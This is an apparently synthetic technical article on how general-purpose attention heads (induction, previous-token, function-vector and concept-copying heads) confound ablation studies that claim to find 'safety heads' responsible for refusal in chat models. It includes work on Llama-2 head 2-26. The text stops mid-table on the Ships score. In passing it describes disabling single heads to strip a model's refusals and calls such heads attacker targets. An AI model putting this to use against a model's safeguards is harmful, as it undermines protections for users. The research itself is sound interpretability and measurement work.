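# General-purpose attention heads in the search for safety heads: induction, copying and positional heads as confounders

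## How induction and previous-token heads work, and how they can be mistaken for safety heads

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It moves information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to the current one. Chat models refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon. Safety localisation is the search for the parts of the network that produce these refusals. The most common method is ablation, in which researchers disable a head, run the harmful requests again, and see whether the model still refuses. If the refusals disappear, the head becomes a candidate "safety head".

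To refuse a harmful request, a model must detect the harm, but it must also read the request correctly, keep track of its topic, and write a coherent sentence. The heads that support these other abilities are used in every other task too, and removing one may stop refusals just as removing a harm-detecting head would. Induction heads and previous-token heads are the best understood of these general-purpose heads. Few studies have measured how much their reported safety heads also do induction or previous-token work, so the overlap is unknown for most published safety heads.

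### Where a head reads and what it carries over

A transformer keeps one running vector for each token, known as the residual stream, and every component reads from these vectors and adds its result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out the standard computation. From the vector at each position the head forms a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For the token at position $t$ it then computes

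$$a_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s ,$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors and $W_O$ is a learned matrix. The attention weights $a_{t,s}$ settle where the head reads. The values and $W_O$ settle what it carries over from there. Either operation can break while the other stays intact.

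The idea of induction heads as a general mechanism goes back to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which defines them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises the model's score for that same token as the next one (copying).

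In the sequence A B C A B, the natural continuation is C, since C followed B the first time. A single head has trouble predicting this. If its keys come from the tokens themselves, a query built from the final B will match the earlier B at position 2, not the C after it.

Two heads in different layers solve the problem together. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the token just before it and writes that token's identity into the vector at the current position. This marks C at position 3 with B, A at position 4 with C, and the Bs at positions 2 and 5 with A. In the later layer, the induction head forms its query at position 5 from the current token, B, and its keys from the marks. Only position 3 is marked with B, so the head attends there. The value at position 3 carries C, and the head's output raises the score of C.

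Deleting the previous-token head makes copying fail, even though the induction head's weights are unchanged. The induction head's query normally matches information that the previous-token head writes at each position about the token before it. Without that information, the induction head reads from the wrong position.

There is good evidence that induction depends on the one-step shift. Olsson and colleagues built the shift into models by making each key a learned mixture of the current token's key and its predecessor's. With these mixed keys, one-layer models showed the sudden early gain in using context that they ordinarily never show. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* by training transformers on an artificial match-and-copy task. Models with 2 to 32 layers solved it, always with previous-token heads in an earlier layer than induction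 heads, while one-layer models never did. In GPT-2, however, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a variant circuit, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, which the induction head then moves forward by one. Some induction heads may therefore not depend on a previous-token head.

In their 2022 paper, Olsson and colleagues made the larger claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text to go on. They studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 head ablations, which gave strong causal evidence for small models made only of attention layers. They did no ablations on the full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and based their argument for those models on induction heads and in-context learning appearing at the same time in training.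 They warned that both might result from a hidden common cause, such as the model learning to combine layers at all. Later researchers attribute part of learning from examples to function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task.

Induction heads can also have other functions. Olsson and colleagues found that one head in their largest model passed the random-token test and also attended to the matching word across English, French and German. Another head that passed the test attended to earlier lines of the same category in an invented labelling scheme, with about 65 per cent of its attention on correct positions. A high induction score therefore shows that a head does at least one thing unrelated to refusal, but it doesn't rule out a role in refusal.

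### Scores for finding these heads

Both kinds of head leave a plain trace in the attention weights, and the usual scores are averages of that trace. For a text in which positions 2 to $T+1$ each have a predecessor, Gonon and colleagues give the previous-token score as

$$\text{PTH} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=2}^{T+1} a_{t,\,t-1}.$$

For induction, the experimenter feeds in $N$ tokens and then the same $N$ tokens again. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, use

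$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1} a_{N+j,\;j+1}.$$

The token at position $N+j$ first occurred at position $j$, so $j+1$ is the position right after that first occurrence. Both scores run from 0 to 1. An untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly, and Gonon and colleagues calculate that this gives a previous-token score of roughly $\ln T / T$ and an induction score of roughly $\ln 2 / N$. With $N = 1000$, the value Bajaj and colleagues used, the untrained induction score is about 0.0007.

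Neither score measures what the head writes. The induction score measures prefix matching but not copying, although the 2022 definition requires both. A head can do well on one and poorly on the other. For example, the translation head that Olsson and colleagues describe scored 0.85 on prefix matching and only 0.20 on copying.

It is also hard to decide how high a head must score to count as an induction head. In four model families of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Bajaj and colleagues report average induction scores between 0.26 and 0.54, with most heads in a model scoring about the same. Heads just inside "the top 100 induction heads" therefore score much like those just outside. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) instead divides the attention a head pays to the target position by what that position would get if attention were spread evenly. With a threshold of 50 times the even share, three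 of the 128 heads in Pythia 1B, a small open model, are induction heads. The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different models and test texts. Still, a statement that a safety head "is not an induction head" means little without the score and cut-off behind it.

### Removing previous-token heads to stop induction

Xu also directly tested the dependence between the two kinds of head in three models of about a billion active parameters. The models had to predict token B at the end of 2,000 sequences of random tokens, in which the pair A B appeared once and A appeared again at the end. Xu zeroed the heads with a previous-token ratio of at least 100, eight or nine per model, and compared the result with removing randomly chosen heads.

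| Model | Previous-token heads removed | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without those heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

In Pythia 1B, the previous-token and induction sets share no heads, so accidentally removing induction heads can't explain the collapse there. The sets partly overlap in the other two models, so the result is less conclusive.

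The baseline accuracies of 4.05 per cent and 1.00 per cent amount to 81 and 20 right answers out of 2,000. Both are far above chance, given nearly ten thousand possible tokens, but the models mostly fail this test even with all their heads intact. A fall from 20 correct answers to none is a weak basis for calculating percentages.

There are also reasons to doubt the control. The three random-head figures are identical to those Xu reports for a different experiment, the removal of three or four induction heads. Xu probably used one set of random ablations for both, in which case the control removed fewer heads than the test did. Results can also vary widely between random draws. In a related run on Pythia 1B, one draw of random heads raised accuracy from 4.05 to 36.05 per cent, while eight more draws averaged 8.02 per cent and ranged from 0.65 to 28.30. Xu looked for a mechanism behind the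 jump and found none. The direction of the main result is very likely right, since it fits everything else known about the circuit, but a single random draw is a weak baseline, both here and in studies of refusal.

### What it means to remove a head

"Removing" a head always means replacing its output with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a reference set of texts. Uniform-attention ablation intervenes earlier in the computation by making the head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see. The head still carries content but no longer selects where that content comes from. Bajaj and colleagues also intervene at this stage, on the attention scores that go into the softmax.

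The choice of ablation method can change which head looks important. Suppose head X adds 3 units to the model's tendency to refuse on every prompt, while head Y adds 2 units on harmful prompts and subtracts 2 on harmless ones. On harmful prompts, zero ablation reduces the tendency to refuse by 3 units for X and 2 for Y, so X ranks first. Mean ablation reverses the order if the reference set is half harmful and half harmless. X's average is 3, so replacing its output with the average changes nothing. Y's average is 0, so the same replacement reduces the tendency to refuse by 2 units. Uniform attention gives the same order as mean ablation, provided X writes the same thing whichever tokens it attends to and Y's effect depends on attending to a particular word. If the reference set contains only harmful prompts, Y's average equals the 2 units it adds on those prompts, so mean ablation detects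 neither head.

X is a simple general-purpose head. It helps maintain the level of refusal but carries no information about the request. Zero ablation is the method most likely to make it look like a safety head.

Zero ablation can also mislead because later layers were trained on a residual stream to which every head contributes, so a sudden zero may disrupt them even when the missing head was irrelevant to the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this explanation and reports that preserving a model's performance on a task required keeping more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead replaces the component with the constant that gives the smallest loss, which gradient descent can find. Any additional loss under zero or mean ablation is then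 an effect of the substituted value and can't be attributed to the missing head.

### How researchers score refusal

One common measure looks only at the first token of the answer. The researchers choose a set $\mathcal{R}$ of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "I", and compute

$$\text{refusal score} = \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t \;-\; \log \sum_{t \notin \mathcal{R}} p_t ,$$

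where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) builds the set separately for each language, from the opening tokens that mark out answers to harmful prompts. *Steering to Say No* (2026) prefers the score to a yes-or-no refusal rate because it registers small shifts that leave the final answer the same.

The second term is a weakness in ablation studies because it covers the entire remaining vocabulary, including nonsense. Suppose an intact model puts 90 per cent of its probability on refusal tokens, for a score of about 2.2. If damage scatters the probability so that only 5 per cent remains on those tokens, the score drops to about −2.9. This looks like a collapse of refusal, even though the model hasn't complied with anything. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) guards against part of this by comparing the refusal tokens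 with a list of compliance tokens ("Sure", "Here", "Step" and so on). It also repeats the measurement with 16 control vocabularies of the same size. If a component pushes towards the real lists no harder than towards the control lists, its effect reflects the size of its output rather than anything specific to refusal. The refusal list still includes "I", which also begins many helpful answers.

The other common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful or non-refusing answer. A non-refusing answer isn't necessarily harmful, and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) scores the two separately. An answer counts as a refusal if it contains any of twelve phrases, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", and a judge model, Llama Guard 2, separately decides whether the answer is safe. The two scores should differ on gibberish,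 which counts as non-refusing because it contains no refusal phrase, but which a sound judge would not find harmful. If an ablation study reports only the phrase count, readers can't tell whether the model now complies with harmful requests or has stopped producing coherent text.

Judges make mistakes as well. If a share $\alpha$ of answers is truly harmful, the reported rate is

$$\alpha \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{FPR},$$

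where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how fast small errors can add up: a judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of failed attempts will credit an attack with about 39.5 per cent of its goals if the attacker gets 50 independent tries at each, even when every try failed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that comparisons between systems go wrong when the judge's error rates differ from one system to the other. An intact model and its ablated copy are two such systems. Say that 10 per cent of answers are truly harmful in both, and that the judge catches 90 per cent of them. If it wrongly flags 2 per cent of the intact model's harmless answers but 15 per cent of the ablated model's rambling ones, the reported rate goes from 10.8 to 22.5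 per cent with no change in real harm.

### Three ways to lose a refusal without losing a safety head

Removing a general-purpose head may leave the model unable to process the request properly. "How do I make a pipe bomb" is dangerous because of how its words combine, and the tokenizer may split even "bomb" into several tokens that an early head has to join. Without that head, the model could treat the request as harmless or unclear and answer it fluently. Early heads such as head 2-26 in Llama-2, whose disruption stopped most refusals, may therefore be general-purpose heads rather than safety heads.

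An experiment by Xu suggests that checking perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, may not reveal when a general-purpose head has been mistaken for a safety head. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on children's stories mixed with a retrieval task, in which the model had to repeat a secret code that appeared earlier in the text. Removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy on the code from 84 to 15 per cent, but raised perplexity on ordinary text only from about 5.5 to 6.2. Removing four other heads from the same layer raised perplexity nearly as much and didn't harm retrieval. The model was tiny and the task wasn't refusal. But if Xu had measured refusal of requests that depended on the code, the four heads needed for retrieval would have looked specific to safety, and the small rise in perplexity would have seemed to confirm it.

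Removing heads may also simply leave the model unable to write coherently. When Xu removed all sixteen heads of that first layer, perplexity rose to about 53. A chat model in such a state produces no refusal phrases, so a phrase-based attack success rate goes up, as if a safeguard had been removed. It also produces few coherent insults, so a toxicity classifier is likely to rate its output as less toxic, as if the intervention had worked. This confusion is the easiest to detect, since perplexity or a reading of the outputs will usually reveal it.

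Alternatively, the model may read and write well enough but have stopped copying from its context. Bajaj and colleagues measured how copying fades in 7-to-9-billion-parameter models as induction heads are removed. They showed each model 500 shuffled common words, repeated the word from the middle of the list, and recorded the probability of the word that had followed it, averaged over 5,000 shuffles. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the probability was 0.0042 with one induction head removed and 0.0002 with a hundred removed. In Mistral, it fell from 0.043 to 0.014. It barely changed in Llama-3.1, which had shown hardly any such copying to begin with. Removing a hundred random heads from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores raised the probability in every model except the base version of Gemma. Bajaj and colleagues think that some other heads may normally suppress copying.

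Toxicity tests often supply the opening of a text and score the model's continuation. If the opening contains slurs, a model that copies less will repeat fewer of them, whatever else is going on inside it. Weaker copying could affect refusal in either direction. It might make attacks fail, because a harmful answer has to stay on the subject of the request and many attacks supply an agreeable opening for the model to continue. It might also make the model lose track of the words that made the request alarming, and so refuse less often.

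### Confounder or mediator

In statistics, a confounder is a common cause of two things that makes one look like the cause of the other. Ablation avoids confounding in this strict sense because it is an intervention. If an experimenter disables a head, nothing else changes, and the model stops refusing, then disabling the head caused the refusals to stop. The problem arises when the researcher infers from "removing this head changes refusal" that "this head is for refusal". Removing a generally useful head would also change refusal, so a study can't tell the two explanations apart unless it measures the head's general usefulness.

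A general-purpose head can also be a mediator, meaning that it is part of the path from the request to the refusal. The head that joins the pieces of "bomb" is one, so an account of refusal that left it out would be incomplete. General-purpose heads can also help attacks succeed. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) reports that zeroing three heads that continue text in Llama-2-7B-Chat lowered the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests from 16.0 to 11.2 per cent, while zeroing random heads lowered it only to 15.6 per cent.

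So the same head may mediate refusal and also confound the claim that it is a safety head. A reading head is as good a target as any for a researcher studying how an attacker could disable refusals, but a researcher who wants to monitor a model's judgement of harm, or strengthen it without side effects, would be looking in the wrong place. If removing a head merely garbles the output, the removal may have caused only general damage, with no path to refusal worth describing.

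Barez and colleagues ask three things of a causal claim about a component: that it be necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it, and specific to it. They score necessity as the share of performance that ablation destroys,

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance with the component ablated}}{\text{performance of the intact model}}.$$

In Xu's figures for Pythia 1B, the three induction heads have a necessity of 0.94 for the induction test, since removing them leaves an accuracy of 0.25 per cent. The eight previous-token heads have a necessity of 1.00. By this measure, the previous-token heads, which only give each position information about the token before it, matter more to induction than the heads that do the copying, probably in part because there are more of them. Someone who had the ablation results but not the attention patterns could easily have labelled the previous-token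 heads "induction heads".

Unlike induction, refusal has no agreed attention pattern that researchers could use to catch a misidentified head. They must instead rely on specificity, by measuring the damage to other tasks and subtracting the largest of it from the damage to refusal. The comparison tasks have to test the general abilities through which a head could affect refusal. Ordinary text prediction detects when a model can no longer write, but Xu's retrieval experiment shows that it can miss a lost ability to retrieve information from the prompt. Testing that ability requires harmless questions whose answers depend on the prompt's exact wording, and testing copying requires something like the repeated word lists.

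## Separating two overlapping kinds of head in tests of in-context learning

Researchers studying few-shot learning have already had to decide which of two overlapping kinds of head is responsible for it. In few-shot learning, a prompt shows several solved examples of a task, such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", and the model must complete a new one. Both kinds of head have an agreed score, so an experimenter can remove one kind and leave the other in place. This makes it easier to see what each control achieves in few-shot learning than in refusal.

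Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, credited induction heads with pattern matching in in-context learning. They removed the 1 per cent of heads in Llama-3-8B with the highest prefix-matching scores, then asked the model to label letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated (Q A Q A) and "Bar" if they didn't. With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy fell from 91.3 to 59.7 per cent, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced it to 85.9 per cent. The gap was smaller in InternLM2-20B, where accuracy was 73.4 per cent after the targeted removal and 86.9 per cent after the random one.

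Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that some heads with high induction scores are also function-vector heads, and that earlier studies blamed the loss of induction for damage caused by losing the function vectors.

### Two scores of different kinds

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven sizes of Pythia, four of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. The smallest has 48 heads, and three of the larger ones have 1,024 each. They measured the induction score, the attention average described earlier, on 1,000 sequences, each consisting of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens.

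The function-vector score comes from activation patching, in which the experimenter copies a component's activation from one run into another. Take the antonym task. The experimenter first runs the model on prompts with ten correct examples and records head $h$'s average output, $\bar a_h$. Next, the experimenter shuffles the answers among the examples, so that "hot" may now go with "short" and the prompt no longer shows what the task is. The last step is to run the model on this shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ with $\bar a_h$ in place of the head's own output. The score is the gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

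$$\text{FV score}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_h := \bar a_h) \;-\; P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the head scores 0.10 on that prompt. The probability rises because the head supplies information about the task that the shuffled examples lack.

Rankings that skip such a baseline can be badly wrong. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects function-vector heads by a different method, which subtracts a null value from each head's average output. Without the subtraction, only five or six of the top ten heads were the same. On one task, the vectors taken from the heads ranked without subtraction failed completely. Those heads had large outputs that were unrelated to the task.

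The function-vector score is also closer than the induction score to what the ablations measure, which is few-shot accuracy. The induction score measures where a head attends in meaningless text, while the function-vector score measures how much a head improves the answer to a few-shot question. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads on 26 tasks and tested the ablations on 19 others, so they didn't simply pick heads that suited the test tasks. Even so, the comparison favors the function-vector heads. Safety heads get a similar advantage whenever researchers choose them for their effect on refusal and then show that removing them affects refusal.

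### Few shared heads, but correlated scores

Yin and Steinhardt defined induction heads and function-vector heads as the top 2 per cent of heads by each score. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the twelve models and 5 to 15 per cent of their heads in the other five. In a model with 1,024 heads, each group has about 20 heads, so a 5 to 15 per cent overlap is one to three heads. Two groups of 20 chosen at random would share about 0.4 heads on average.

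The zero overlaps are weaker evidence than they seem, at least for small models. In the 48-head model, 2 per cent of the heads is one head, so each group has only one member, and the two will rarely be the same head, however the mechanisms are related.

Percentiles are more informative here. In most of the models, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. A typical function-vector head is therefore in the top tenth for induction but not in the top 2 per cent, so removing the top tenth of heads by induction score will also remove many function-vector heads.

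Training history may explain the correlation. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads turn into induction heads. They conjecture that learning induction helps heads develop the more complex function-vector mechanism, but some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training.

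Function-vector heads also differ among themselves. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that, in three Pythia models, some of the heads most sensitive to the example labels work against the correct answer. Ablating a mixed group measures only the net effect, which could hide large contributions in both directions.

### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt introduced a method they call ablation with exclusion to separate the two correlated mechanisms. To remove $n$ function-vector heads, they took the $n$ heads with the highest function-vector scores, skipping any in the top 2 per cent by induction score. They chose induction heads the same way, skipping any in the top 2 per cent by function-vector score. They removed between 1 and 20 per cent of all heads, replacing each head's output with its average over the task prompts, and compared the result with removing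 random heads.

When heads on both lists were not excluded, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, which in turn reduced it more than removing random heads. The curves for function-vector and induction heads converged as more heads were removed, as one would expect if the two lists increasingly overlapped.

Most of the effect of removing induction heads disappeared when the top function-vector heads were spared. In models above a billion parameters, it did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious harm, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model the two kinds of head mattered about equally, which may be one reason earlier work on small models favoured induction. The main pattern also held when Yin and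 Steinhardt replaced head outputs with zeros or with the output of another random head.

This is good evidence that, in the larger models, induction heads with little function-vector activity are not the main source of few-shot accuracy. It doesn't show what the mixed heads do, because exclusion measures only what each group contributes without the heads they share. Suppose that removing 20 induction heads lowers accuracy by 12 points, but removing only the 17 that aren't also function-vector heads lowers it by 1 point. The three mixed heads are evidently important, but the experiment doesn't show whether they help by copying, by carrying information about the task, or both.

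The separation is also incomplete. A head at the 95th percentile of induction scores isn't in the top 2 per cent, so it can stay in the "function-vector heads without induction" group. So the function-vector heads whose removal did so much damage were not free of induction activity. This matters less for the opposite result, because in the larger models, removing up to a fifth of all heads, chosen by induction score, did little more damage than removing random heads, even though the removed heads still included some function-vector activity.

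Exclusion doesn't directly address one of Crosbie and Shutova's experiments. They blocked the high-scoring heads from attending to the positions that induction would lead them to, rather than removing the heads. This alone lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the repetition task from 91.3 to 65.3 per cent, so the heads seem to depend on that attention pattern. But in the letter tasks, the blocked positions were the labels, line breaks and colons of the examples. A function-vector head probably also has to read the labels to work out the task, so blocking them would disable either mechanism.

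Researchers could apply the same control to refusal by leaving the top induction and function-vector heads out of the ranking before ablating the rest, much as some work on bias leaves out heads that matter for perplexity. They would still have to decide what to do with any general-purpose head that also mediates refusal.

### Two measures, two verdicts

Part of the disagreement arises because "in-context learning" refers to two different measurements. One is few-shot accuracy, the share of new questions that a model gets right after seeing examples. Olsson and colleagues had instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference.

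With exclusion, which kind of head mattered more depended on the measure. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy. For the token-loss difference, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters, though the margin shrank as models grew. In models below 160 million, neither kind mattered more than random heads. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the biggest reason for their disagreement with earlier work. A ranking of heads therefore holds only for the measure used to produce it, and this also applies to rankings based on different measures of refusal.

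In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the exclusion experiment on grown and looped models. A grown model starts training with a few layers and gains more when the trainers duplicate a block of existing ones. A looped model applies one block of layers more than once in each pass. The researchers mainly compared one model of each kind with an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

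The split between the measures reappeared in all three designs. Removing function-vector heads did more harm to few-shot performance, and removing induction heads did more harm to the token-loss difference. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more on both measures than the ordinary model did. With 9 per cent of heads removed, induction heads eventually mattered more than function-vector heads for predicting late tokens in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary one. Each design had only one training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a list of "general-purpose" heads, or their relative importance, applies from one architecture to another.

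Kapl and colleagues also found that the token-loss difference declined during training in all their models, because predictions of early tokens improved faster than predictions of late ones. The score can therefore fall even when a model gets better at predicting both. An ablation that harms early predictions could also raise the score without improving the model's use of context.

### Copying tokens and copying concepts

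Excluding every induction head would still miss some copying heads, because the usual induction score uses random tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish token copiers, which reproduce text one token at a time, from concept copiers, which carry the meaning of a whole word. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", which the tokenizer splits into several tokens, a token copier attends to the first token and a concept copier to the last.

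In Llama-2-7B, removing token copiers destroyed the ability to copy nonsense but did not impair translation. Removing concept copiers impaired performance on translation, synonym and antonym tasks, but not verbatim copying. With 32 token copiers removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it had been told to repeat.

Concept copiers correlate weakly with function-vector heads, and in both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues tested, the strongest concept copier was also the strongest function-vector head. But in translation, patching concept copiers from another prompt changed which word the model translated, while patching function-vector heads changed the language it answered in. For refusal, concept copiers may be the more worrying confounder, because the danger of a request usually lies in its meaning, not its exact tokens. A head that scores low on the random-token test could still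 be a concept copier.

### How little it takes to beat random heads

All of these studies, like many studies of safety heads, compare their chosen heads with random ones. This comparison is necessary, but it is an easier test to pass than it looks.

Imagine a model with 1,024 heads, of which 10 are essential to reading any prompt at all, so that losing even one of them ruins the output. A researcher removes 20 chosen heads, refusal collapses, and 20 random heads serve as the control. The probability that the random draw misses all ten essential heads is

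$$\frac{\binom{1014}{20}}{\binom{1024}{20}} \approx 0.82.$$

A random set of 5 heads has a probability of about 0.95 of including none of the ten heads that every task needs. Most random controls will therefore show no damage, whether the chosen heads detect harm or merely include one of those ten. A larger effect than random heads shows that the chosen heads matter more than typical heads, but only comparison tasks can show that they matter specifically for refusal.

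More draws help only if the study reports their spread. With five independent draws of 20 heads, the chance that at least one includes an essential head is about 63 per cent. But the median will still show no damage about 96 per cent of the time, because it changes only if at least three draws include an essential head.

The effects of random controls can vary widely. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) removed a group of 24 heads from GPT-2, which reduced the model's ability to benefit from repeated text by 13.5 per cent. The median reduction across five random controls was 5.6 per cent, but the largest was 36.1 per cent, so the group's effect was within the range of the controls.

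Removing random heads can also improve a model, as in Xu's runs on Pythia 1B, and this inflates the contrast with removing induction heads. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained small models from scratch and removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer. In their smallest model trained only on natural text, this lowered the score on a set of few-shot tasks by 22.6 per cent, while removing an equal number of random heads raised it by 17.0 per cent. Reporting only the gap between the two would nearly double the apparent effect. In a model of the same size that had seen extra copying exercises in training, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, yet removing them lowered the score by only 4.9 per cent, so a high induction score doesn't guarantee that the model depends on the head.

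Bajaj and colleagues left the top 300 heads by induction score out of their random pool, which changes the control again. If their models have the correlation that Yin and Steinhardt found, this also removes most function-vector heads from the control but leaves them among the heads under test. A difference between the two groups could then come from either the induction or the function-vector mechanism.

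### Matching the layers

Heads in different layers do different work, and removing an early head can disturb everything after it. Crosbie and Shutova therefore drew their random heads from the same layers as the induction heads, in equal numbers. If three induction heads were in layer 24, they drew three random heads from layer 24, so a choice of more sensitive layers can't explain the large differences they found.

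Suppose the imaginary model has 32 layers of 32 heads, and all ten essential heads are in the first layer, as are the researcher's five chosen heads. Five heads drawn at random from the whole model will include no essential heads with probability 0.95. If the five are drawn from the first layer, that probability is only 0.13, so a layer-matched control will usually expose the problem. Layer matching offers much less protection if the essential heads are scattered across the model. In either case, it does not test whether a head is specific to the behaviour within its layer.

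Wang ran both kinds of control on six models. In the test, a model receives 128 random tokens and then the same 128 again. The model's repetition gain is its average prediction loss on the first block minus that on the second. Wang removed the five heads with the highest induction scores and, separately, a larger group closely connected to them through the model's weights. The table shows the share of the gain that each removal destroyed, with random controls matched to the larger group.

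| Model | Size of larger group | Five induction heads | Larger group | Random, layer-matched | Random, same number only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
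| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

In Pythia-160m, layer-matched heads did four times as much damage as heads drawn without regard to layer, so an unmatched control would have made the result look stronger. In Pythia-2.8B, layer matching failed because the larger group held more than half the heads in 17 layers. Too few other heads were left to draw from, so 222 of the 443 "random" heads came from the group itself. GPT-Neo lost most of its gain under either control, and Wang treats this result as a caveat rather than as evidence.

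The column for five induction heads also matters for interpreting null results. In GPT-2-medium, removing the five heads barely reduced the gain, but removing the rest of the group while keeping those five eliminated 75.4 per cent of it. Other heads can evidently take over the copying, so when an ablation leaves a behaviour intact, the removed heads may still have been producing it in the original model.

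### The cost on ordinary text

A share above 100 per cent, as in GPT-2-large, means that after the ablation the model predicted the second block worse than the first. Its loss rose from 12.56 to 14.73 nats (units based on natural logarithms) on the first block and from 0.24 to 15.77 on the second. The first block contains nothing to copy, so the rise there can't come from lost copying. On natural text, the loss rose by 4.8 nats per token, which multiplies perplexity by about 120.

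In the smallest GPT-2, removing the 30-head group left the first-block loss almost unchanged, going from 12.61 to 12.41, but raised the second-block loss from 0.21 to 11.76. The model had stopped copying but was otherwise largely intact. Loss on natural text rose by 0.51 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.7. Some of that increase comes directly from losing the ability to copy, since ordinary text also repeats itself. Removing only the five induction heads raised natural-text loss by 0.09 nats.

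If Wang had reported only the share of the repetition gain destroyed, GPT-2-large would have looked like the most successful ablation of the six.

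## One early head in Llama-2 whose disruption stopped most refusals

Disrupting one of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 chat model from Meta, is enough to stop most of the model's refusals. Zhou, Yu and colleagues reported this in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The head is head 26 in layer 2, written 2-26. It is so near the input that one would naturally suspect it has a general-purpose role. Their study included more controls than most of its kind, so we can tell fairly precisely which versions of that suspicion remain plausible.

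### The Ships score

Zhou and colleagues score a head by comparing the intact model with a copy in which that head no longer works. Both versions read the same harmful request $q$ and assign a probability to every possible next token. The Safety Head Important Score, or Ships, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

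$$\text{Ships}(q,h) = \sum_i p_i \,\ln \frac{p_i}{p_i^{(-h)}},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ in the intact model and $p_i^{(-h)}$ its probability once head $h$ is disrupted.

The score takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write an answer. Zhou and colleagues say their method takes 6 GPU hours, against roughly 850 for methods that generate a full answer for each head. They justify the score by arguing that an aligned model's refusals are very uniform, so any departure from the usual distribution on a harmful request suggests a move towards compliance.

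That inference doesn't always hold, as an invented example shows. Suppose the intact model gives refusing continuations a total probability of 0.95, complying ones 0.04 and nonsense 0.01. Disrupting head A makes the model comply, while disrupting head B makes it produce nonsense.

| Outcome | Intact | A disrupted | Contribution to A's score | B disrupted | Contribution to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
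| Refuse | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.797 | 0.05 | 2.797 |
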